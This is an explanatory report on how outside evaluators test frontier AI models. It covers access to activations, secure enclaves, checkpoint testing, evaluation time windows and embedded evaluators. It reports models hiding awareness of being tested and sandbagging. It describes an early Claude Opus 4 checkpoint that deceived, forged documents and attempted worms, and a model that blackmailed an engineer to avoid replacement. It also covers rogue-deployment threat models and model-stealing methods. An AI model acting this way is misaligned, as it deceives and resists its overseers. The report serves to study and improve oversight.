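Activations have so far been most clearly useful for finding evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the reasoning trace. Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, using both probes built from contrasting prompts and a tool that puts activations into words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found verbalised awareness in 0.8% of cases and unverbalised awareness, which an evaluator with only the traces would have missed, in 6.5%.

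Anthropic later used a method called natural language autoencoders, which also translates activations into text. The translations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The higher figure doesn't show that awareness had grown, because the method was different and the tests may have been too. There is also no independent record of what a model has recognised to check the translations against, so a fluent one may be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

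Steering gives better evidence that this awareness matters. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Researchers saw a similar result when they edited o3's suspicions out of its reasoning, but steering can also affect suspicions that don't appear in the written reasoning.

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models. Apollo Research argued for equal access jointly with AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies. They propose that if a developer's own testers used activations, or an interface for turning down a model's evaluation awareness, the developer would have to offer outsiders the same access unless it could show that this was unnecessary or that something else worked as well. Apollo would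 benefit from such a rule, but Apollo is right that outsiders who see only text cannot check a figure like 6.5%.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known evidence that depth of access matters comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that didn't know the aim then investigated the model. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), recounts that three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, did not.

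This fits the argument for deep access, but four teams are too few to show much. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the interface. Three successes out of three are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%. Because the successful teams had both the training data and the weights, the result doesn't show which of the two they needed, and a developer could share its training data with evaluators without giving them access to the model's activations.

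Taylor's sandbagging game was less encouraging, because the evaluating team had access to the models' activations from the start and still did badly. But this was only one team, and its opponents had designed the models to fool it.

### Benchmarks in which internals helped little

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, based on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to confess when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

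| What the agent could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has the target write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

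The three best tools didn't need access to the model's internals. Tools that used internals helped on the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse. Honesty steering did particularly badly because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

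In one case, tools that used the model's internals helped a great deal, but two black-box tools helped slightly more. The model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often name, in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of the two black-box tools.

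The agent also failed to use some good evidence. One model cheated at programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done better, so these results partly measure the agent's skill.

The winning "black-box" tools also use more access than an ordinary chat page gives. Such a page doesn't let a user write the start of the model's reply or send text without the chat format. A developer could help evaluators considerably by allowing both, and this would reveal much less about the model's design than sharing activations would.

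*Pando* (2026) suggests when access to internals is useful. An agent saw ten examples of a model's decisions and had to predict others. In some versions the model explained its decisions faithfully, and in others it gave misleading explanations or none. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting matched or beat every method that used internals. Internals helped only when the tool isolated the features that determined the decision, and most tools didn't. Evaluators need internals most when they can't trust what a model writes about itself, but access to activations doesn't guarantee that they'll have a tool that can interpret them.

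All these studies deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool that finds implanted behaviours may not find those that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their implanted behaviours were easier to find, since narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. The benchmarks therefore don't support a developer's claim that access to internals is useless or an evaluator's claim that it is sufficient. Evaluation awareness is still the best reason to ask for this access, because better prompting may never reveal a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

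### What a developer risks

Researchers at RUSI, the British defence institute, held three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists to identify the risks of third-party access. The result is the Access–Risk Matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper that Google supported. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access. The table shows part of the matrix.

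| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying and outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| The servers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

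RUSI considers the ability to change internals the riskiest type of access, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. That danger is much smaller if the evaluator works on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards. RUSI's matrix also groups activations and weights under "reading internals", although a thief who copies the weights has the whole model and someone who sees activations through an interface has only clues about it. The "high" rating for theft therefore fits weights much better than activations, which makes it a weak reason for a developer to refuse to share activations. RUSI calls its ratings indicative.

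Handing out copies of a model is a known danger because a developer can't recall a file that strangers have copied, the way it can cancel a password. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Even output probabilities can reveal design secrets, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last step turns perhaps 4,000 internal values into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Because this step uses the same multiplication for every prompt, the lists of scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects a little over 4,000 full lists can work out that number, which is the model's width and a good clue to its size. A developer can make this harder by returning probabilities for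 only the few most likely tokens. Charnock and colleagues add that access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering easier still, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. One began after a researcher put an AI-written app online in March and a flaw silently disabled its login. An attacker asked an agent running there for its API key, which worked only for public models, and the agent handed it over. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice sooner because it was accustomed to heavy usage and odd error messages during evaluations.

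The attack in May was more worrying. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. At the time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data, including some output from sensitive models that METR had stored there by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public services from its internal ones.

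METR's losses were limited partly because it didn't hold a copy of a frontier model's weights. An evaluator that did would attract better-equipped attackers and need defences that a nonprofit may struggle to pay for. This burden would be the same whether or not the developer keeps its promises, since thieves have no reason to care about that.

### Studying a model that nobody can take away

A developer could avoid much of this risk if evaluators could compute on a model's internals and leave with only their results. The main technology for this is secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's processor and memory. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check the chip's digital signature. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's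 owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.

The developer and the evaluator each compare the signed hash with the one they expect. If it matches, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the results they agreed on and shuts down. Either side can keep part of its code secret, as long as the system can confirm that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

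In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had tried a double-blind evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested the model with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own set. Google couldn't see the questions, so it couldn't train a later model on them, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute had used only five questions and GPT-2, an old and tiny model.

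The pilot still tested only the model's answers, and nobody outside Google studied the model's internals. The evaluators also had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Trask and colleagues explain that Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, and that outsiders couldn't inspect all of the code for running the model because some of it was proprietary to Google. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. The model ran on a single Nvidia chip, but the largest models need many.

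Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system that gives evaluators more access to internals. An evaluator can record activations, steer the model and calculate gradients inside an enclave, while other software controls what leaves it. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used. Running the interpretability tools inside the enclave took 33% to 38% longer than running them outside it.

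Most of the delay came from the tools. In one set of timings, the model took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with the tools attached, before any encryption. The enclave raised that to 2.168 seconds. The tools stop the chip from using a shortcut, replaying a recorded sequence of operations, but McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that better software could restore it for most layers. Even a fivefold slowdown would be tolerable for an evaluator who needs activations from a few thousand conversations.

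*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combines similar parts into what it calls a glass-box evaluation. An enclave holds the model, a standard interface provides measurements without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit limits how much information can leave. A probe suits this arrangement because the evaluator may need only its score and not the raw activations, which would reveal the number and width of the model's layers. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

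Some specialists have been more cautious about the enclaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that evaluations inside them were one to four years away. It said that it was unclear how well existing enclaves would withstand a determined attack, and that developers might need new chips. Developers have their own reasons to solve these problems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running commercial models in enclaves to protect customers' data, the weights or both. A company that builds such a system for its customers also builds part of what evaluators need.

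### Cheaper access and weaker excuses

Enclaves reduce the common cost, *k*, for every developer, but they don't make an embarrassing finding less likely or less harmful. Nobody has measured how this affects developers' choices, but the earlier worked example shows what effect to expect. In that example, a copy of the weights had a common cost of 15, and the chance of a damaging finding was 0.1 for the committed developer and 0.7 for the uncommitted one. Suppose an enclave allows the same tests at a common cost of 5, and a reputation for commitment is still worth 10.

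| Arrangement | Common cost *k* | Damage *L* | Total cost (committed / uncommitted) | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators hold a copy of the weights | 15 | 20 | 17 / 29 | Neither |
| Enclave, findings published | 5 | 20 | 7 / 19 | Only the committed developer |
| Enclave, developer can hold back findings | 5 | 4 | 5.4 / 7.8 | Both |

The enclave saves each developer 10, so the gap between them stays at 12. But the committed developer now agrees to the tests, so a refusal is informative, unlike when the only option was to hand over a copy.

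The last row depends on who controls what leaves the enclave. A rule that blocks raw activations but lets probe scores through protects the developer's designs. If the developer can also block a score because it looks bad, the enclave protects the developer's reputation too, and even an uncommitted developer can safely agree to the access. The two sides would have to settle these rules before the test, when neither knows the results. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were already a bigger obstacle than computing power.

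RUSI's matrix lists many good reasons for caution, but RUSI still recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. A developer can object that nobody has publicly shown outsiders studying the internals of a closed frontier model in an enclave. That is a fair reason not to start with the developer's largest model, but a poor reason to refuse a trial on a small one. Google has already put a small model in an enclave for outsiders to query.

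## Which version is tested, and for how long

Even an evaluator with full access to a model's internals studies only one version of it for a limited time. By the time the public gets the model, the developer may have trained it further, added filters and given it new tools. Some difference between the tested and released versions is hard to avoid. Outside testing has to begin before release to affect the release decision, and developers often keep improving a model until shortly before a launch date they have already chosen. Waiting for the finished version would leave evaluators only a few days or delay the launch.

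### What changes before the launch

An early test can be wrong in either direction, depending on what the developer does next.

| What the developer does after the test | How the early result misleads |
|---|---|
| Trains the model further on difficult tasks | It understates what the model can do |
| Adds tools or lets the model read longer inputs | It understates what the model can do |
| Trains the model to refuse and behave better | It overstates how readily the model does harm |
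| Puts filters around the model | It overstates what users can get from it |
| Teaches the model, perhaps by accident, to recognise tests or hide suspicious reasoning | It may be more accurate than a test of the final version |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. If a problem disappears late in training, the developer may have cured it or may only have taught the model not to show it, and testing the final version may not reveal which.

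Abilities don't always grow steadily either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that some checkpoints did better on tests related to weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of each model, including helpful-only ones, and gave its decision-makers the scores from all of them. This errs on the side of caution because the best of several scores tends to be too high. If five checkpoints were equally able and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the best score would be 2.3 points too high on average.

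### GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4

GPT-4 is the best-known early case, and its tests were likely to underestimate the model. Before its release in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help, and found it ineffective. But OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that the testers were not allowed to fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could read longer inputs. According to miclchen, OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts about seven months before the release but did not say how long they had access to the model.

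Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint for sabotage and deception. This version looked worse than the final one was supposed to be. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and that it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally".

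Anthropic had noticed much the same behaviour, and attributed most of it to the early checkpoint obeying harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt for a helpful assistant. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several other changes to control the problem.

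The table shows how much of this Anthropic had checked on the final model by the time it published the system card.

| Behaviour | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and sabotage in Apollo's tests | More than in any frontier model Apollo had studied | No results on these tests |
| Helping to sell sham medical products when the system prompt asked for it | Almost every time | About as rare as in earlier Claude models, in Anthropic's tests |
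| Giving harmful answers when the user had written the start of the reply | A serious weakness | Slightly worse than earlier models, in Anthropic's tests |
| Continuing an escape from Anthropic's servers that it believed it had already begun | Ordinary training did little to discourage it | Still largely present |

Anthropic believed, from similar scenarios in its own automated audits, that the final model would behave roughly like other deployed models on Apollo's tests. That is plausible, because Anthropic had found a specific cause and measured a large improvement in related behaviour. But Anthropic chose the substitute tests, and in one of its extreme scenarios the final model resorted to blackmail more often than earlier models did. The model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and it blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs even when it was told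 that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as the only alternative to accepting replacement, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Apollo had already written its tests, so rerunning them on the final version should have taken much less work than the first round. Outsiders would have learned far more from the results than from Anthropic's opinion of what they would have been.

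Anthropic published Apollo's advice and admitted that it had no results for the final model. The disclosure brought it some bad publicity. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the worms and the forged documents, though it made clear that they came from an early version. A developer that cared only about looking safe could have withheld both the advice and the admission.

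### How many days evaluators get

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, similarly says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" when the system is substantially new.

Few published evaluations have come close. The periods in this table come from a list that miclchen compiled with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked. The last column converts them into approximate business days.

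| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time before release | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, beginning 4 weeks before release | 15 to 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
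| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days with two checkpoints | 6 |

The table includes only evaluations with a published length, so they may not be typical. GPT-5 is the only model in it that could have met the standard. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it is unclear whether METR had access until the release. METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to act on them.

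In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were still getting days with a model instead of weeks. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

A short access window leaves disproportionately little time for testing because some of the work takes the same time however long the window is. Evaluators have to connect their software to the model, find out which tasks are broken and learn how the model behaves. If that takes three days, five days of access leave two for testing, while 20 days leave 17. Four times as much access gives more than eight times as much testing time. A new checkpoint halfway through can use up some of the remaining time, since evaluators have to repeat tests on it or explain why the old results still apply.

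Apollo faced a version of this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo had even less time to test than those dates suggest. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. This was probably more useful to the public than a hurried report, which readers could have mistaken for a clean result. But it also meant that Apollo, which had advised against an early version of Opus 4, had no verdict on its successor nine months later.

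Developers can reasonably object that the 20-day standard is too long for how often they release models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and at that pace a four-week test of every model would take up 40% of the time between releases. The code and AEF-1 both allow shorter tests, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that their lowest level of access might suit a minor update. But the developer usually decides which updates count as minor, and it may not know whether an update is minor until someone has tested the model.

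### An early version instead of the final one

A developer gains a lot and gives up little when evaluators test an early checkpoint but not the final model. It doesn't have to delay the launch, and it can still report that outsiders tested the model before release. It can mention good results in the system card and respond to bad ones by saying that it has since fixed the problem, which may well be true.

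That freedom to disown bad results makes access a weaker signal of a developer's commitment. Saying "we have fixed that since" could limit the damage from a bad result about as well as controlling publication does, so even an uncommitted developer might grant deep access. A committed developer would say the same thing, and outsiders can't tell the two apart without seeing a second test.

The developer and the evaluator could agree beforehand that the evaluator will repeat its most important tests on the release version and publish both sets of results. This would take a few days at the end rather than four weeks, because the evaluator would already have built and debugged the tests. It would also protect a developer that had fixed the problem, since the improvement would appear in an independent report.

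### Checkpoints throughout training

Evaluators could test a series of checkpoints during training as well as the final model. This demands much more of the developer. OpenAI did something like it in 2024, when it gave outside testers versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work, starting about ten weeks before launch.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) makes the fullest case for routine third-party assessments during training. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming. It argues that a scheming model can get past tests of the final version only if it has good judgement about when to misbehave and researchers can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. Earlier in training, the model may be easier to catch.

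A longer version of the post, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, explains how the evidence might fade. A model that misbehaves too openly gets corrected and may learn to be more careful. Reasoning that it once had to write out may become automatic, especially if training penalises long answers. Even without penalising the reasoning directly, the developer may contribute to this loss by training the model on nicer-looking examples each time its staff find an alarming passage.

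According to the post, it is more likely than not that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect at the end. The direct evidence for this is thin. On the same Apollo tests, GPT-5.6 wrote less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, perhaps because it recognised the tests so easily that it had no need to say so, or perhaps because it was less suspicious. Apollo also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a model become a schemer of this kind outside an experiment, so it is asking developers to prepare for something that may not happen.

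There is better evidence that early checkpoints can reveal where a strange behaviour came from. One early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company that Anthropic had invented for an experiment on deceptive models. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment, which had ended up in the training data without the prompts that explained the fiction. It trained most of the behaviour away, so an evaluator with only the final model might have seen an occasional odd remark and been unable to explain it.

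Apollo proposes three kinds of assessment, and a developer could start with the easiest.

| Assessment | What evaluators examine | What they could learn | Main worry for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Versions from during training, with their raw reasoning | When a behaviour appeared and whether it later vanished | A leak of many traces could help a rival train its model |
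| Data inspections | Training examples, practice tasks and rewards | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Evaluators can't forget trade secrets they have learned |
| Process reviews | A record of what the developer noticed and how it responded | Whether it fixed the cause or covered up the symptom | Fewer secrets at stake than in a data inspection |

In the simplest checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the transcripts. This requires no interface, but evaluators have to trust the developer to use the right checkpoints and leave nothing out, and they can't follow up on surprising results. For data inspections, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

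Data inspections could also uncover a password like those in Greenblatt's experiments, since it would have to appear somewhere in the training data. A company might use such a password to hide its model's skill at AI research from regulators.

Process reviews seem the most relevant to whether a developer means its promises, because they cover what it did when it saw a warning sign. Apollo reports that developers' staff tend to trace a model's bad behaviour to a specific fault in the data, and worries that they are under pressure to do so. The dataset omitted from Opus 4's training was a fault of this kind, though Anthropic, to its credit, said that the omission did not explain everything. An uncommitted developer would presumably have more quick fixes in its records and more reason to keep them private, and it would be writing those records itself. Evaluators who also had the checkpoints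 could at least look for sudden changes in behaviour that were missing from the records.

By September, Apollo Research was also arguing that a model can do harm before there is a final version to test. It wrote that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers also use new models for their own work, often long before release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said that public release was "just no longer the important barrier for harm". In October, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to support before it continues to develop frontier models safely. One is that training never gave the model an incentive to subvert its developer, which a test of the final version can't establish.

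Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it intends to carry out these assessments, but others have reached similar conclusions. The AI Security Institute earlier suggested testing a model whenever it overtakes the previous best during training, and again after major post-release updates. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by several of the researchers who devised the three access levels, recommends continuous assessment. OpenAI has agreed to a four-month pilot in which Apollo will assess models throughout training, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

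### Why developers might object

Tests of unfinished models can be very misleading. Anthropic's earliest checkpoints of Opus 4 were often incoherent and claimed a wide range of goals, including ending human civilisation, while the final version usually stated harmless ones. A headline about the early goals would have alarmed people for little reason. Apollo accepts the general point in the longer version of its post. If an early checkpoint uses slurs and the final one doesn't, the early behaviour no longer matters, because anyone can check the final model for slurs. Early evidence is useful only for problems that are hard to find in the final model.

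More testing also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a harmless checkpoint 5% of the time, ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another, so the real figure would probably be lower, but evaluators would still need to repeat an alarming test before publishing the result. They would also need to state which version they tested and what happened to the behaviour in later versions.

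In reply to the complaint that testing slows work, Apollo says evaluators can study checkpoints while training continues, so the launch need not wait for them. This avoids the delay, but someone at the company still has to supply the checkpoints and answer questions, and Apollo itself describes developers' alignment teams as rushed and short of resources. The burden is smaller for a company like Anthropic, which already saves and tests checkpoints for its own purposes. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has an appendix on how early alignment tests influenced training. Because tests can influence training, outsiders have a reason to keep some of theirs secret from the developer.

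### What delay does to the signal

Waiting for evaluators hurts a developer most when a rival is about to release a similar model, because the developer may lose customers and attention with every week of testing. The harm depends on the market and is mostly the same whether or not the developer means its safety promises.

The numbers in this table are also invented. They start from the earlier example of deep access with published findings, where a reputation for commitment was worth 10, and now include the loss caused by delay. The five-day case assumes that hurried evaluators find no more than black-box testers would.

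| Testing arrangement | Cost of delay | Total cost (committed / uncommitted) | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days before launch, with a comfortable lead | 2 | 9 / 19 | Only the committed developer |
| 20 days before launch, in a close race | 10 | 17 / 27 | Neither |
| 5 days before launch, in a close race | 2.5 | 8.5 / 9.5 | Both |
| During training, in a close race | 0 | 7 / 17 | Only the committed developer |

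In a close race, even a committed developer refuses the 20-day test, so refusing it is weak evidence of a lack of commitment. Agreeing to five days is also weak evidence of commitment, because any developer would accept a delay that short. Observers can learn something from the length of a window only if they also know how much the developer stood to lose by waiting. OpenAI's four weeks with METR before GPT-5's release may reflect its attitude to safety, its market position that summer or an early start.

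Testing during training removes most of the delay but keeps the risk of exposure, so in this example only the committed developer accepts it, even in a close race. If the extra staff time added more than 3 to the common cost, the committed developer would refuse too. A developer that refuses such testing can't blame its launch date, though it can still cite a staff shortage or a fear of losing trade secrets.

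## Evaluators working inside the company

Checkpoints show what a model was like at each stage of training, but safety also depends on how carefully the developer's staff use it. They may run a risky model safely or, if careless, do harm with a milder one. Apollo Research says an evaluator would need to know, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every place where its models run and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

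Querying a model can't answer either question, so an evaluator needs training records, logs of how staff use unreleased models in their own work, and conversations with the people in charge of them. The assessment then covers the company as well as its models, including how the models are used inside the company before release. Apollo worries that during this period a misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt the training of its successor.

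### Four companies and a silent exit

METR tried this kind of assessment on four developers at once in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going.

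METR examined whether AI agents at these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could stand up well to security and monitoring. The evidence on opportunity depended heavily on the companies' own safeguards, which testers can't see if they only have access to the model through an interface.

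METR had more independence than in its earlier work. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

The other terms were more favorable to the companies. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. A company could withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it approved some of that information for publication. So it could apparently read METR's findings before deciding whether to appear in the public report.

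A company's absence is even harder to interpret because the company may have joined, read something it disliked and left silently. The report also doesn't help much in ranking the four companies that stayed, because METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between them on capabilities or safety.

Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without any note in the text. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes omitted an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It explained that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies.

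METR deserves credit for admitting all this, and it stands by its conclusions. But readers can't tell how much harsher the report would have been if METR hadn't needed the companies to invite it back.

### What METR asks for

In October, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* described more precisely what an inside evaluator should do and receive. It divides the work into three assessments. The alignment assessment examines a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be hiding evidence of worse problems. The control assessment evaluates whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm. The last assessment measures how much faster the models' abilities are growing because the developer uses AI in its own research.

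For this work, METR asks for transcripts of what models did inside the company, including during training. It also wants to sample from checkpoints and have a computing budget of about 400 million input tokens a minute.

Training transcripts and checkpoints can help an evaluator tell whether a problem that disappeared during training was fixed or only hidden. The evaluator can see what the developer rewarded at the time, then study the behaviour directly in an earlier checkpoint.

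The large token budget makes sense because the important events may be very rare. Suppose one internal transcript in 100,000 contains an attempt to disable a monitor. An evaluator who reads 1,000 transcripts has about a 1% chance of coming across such an attempt. Reading 300,000 raises the chance to about 95%, on the optimistic assumption that every case is recognised. Only a model could read that many transcripts, and the text it reads is counted as input tokens.

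If each transcript is 200,000 tokens long, METR's budget covers 2,000 transcripts a minute, and the larger search takes two and a half hours. Searching the transcripts of METR's 789 runs of GPT-5 in 2025 would have taken 24 seconds at the same length.

At the earlier assumed price of $10 per million tokens, such a search would cost $600,000, though a developer running its own model would pay less. This access, like the right to retrain a model, could be nearly worthless with a small computing budget.

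Some work on control has already happened inside companies. METR stress-tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents and found new weaknesses at both.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same.

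Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and a place to work. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that the METR team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This is more specific than calling the access "employee-like", since employees of the same company may see very different amounts. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions.

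In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. Each agreement has its own subject and terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one set of terms in detail, and Mowshowitz quotes many of the others.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
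| Models | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk team | Apollo: selected public and unreleased models. Transluce: a handful, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Raw reasoning traces | Anthropic had already shared them for the *Frontier Risk Report* | Transluce can read them |
| Training and checkpoints | Amodei's pledge covers training as well as finished models | Apollo: selected checkpoints and relevant training data. METR: checkpoints and transcripts from one large training run |
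| Conversations with staff | METR works in Anthropic's offices, and had interviewed staff for an earlier review | Apollo can talk to researchers, but faces limits on publishing what they say |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Pay | METR accepts none | METR and Transluce accept none. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and equipment |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | Unclear | OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
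| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
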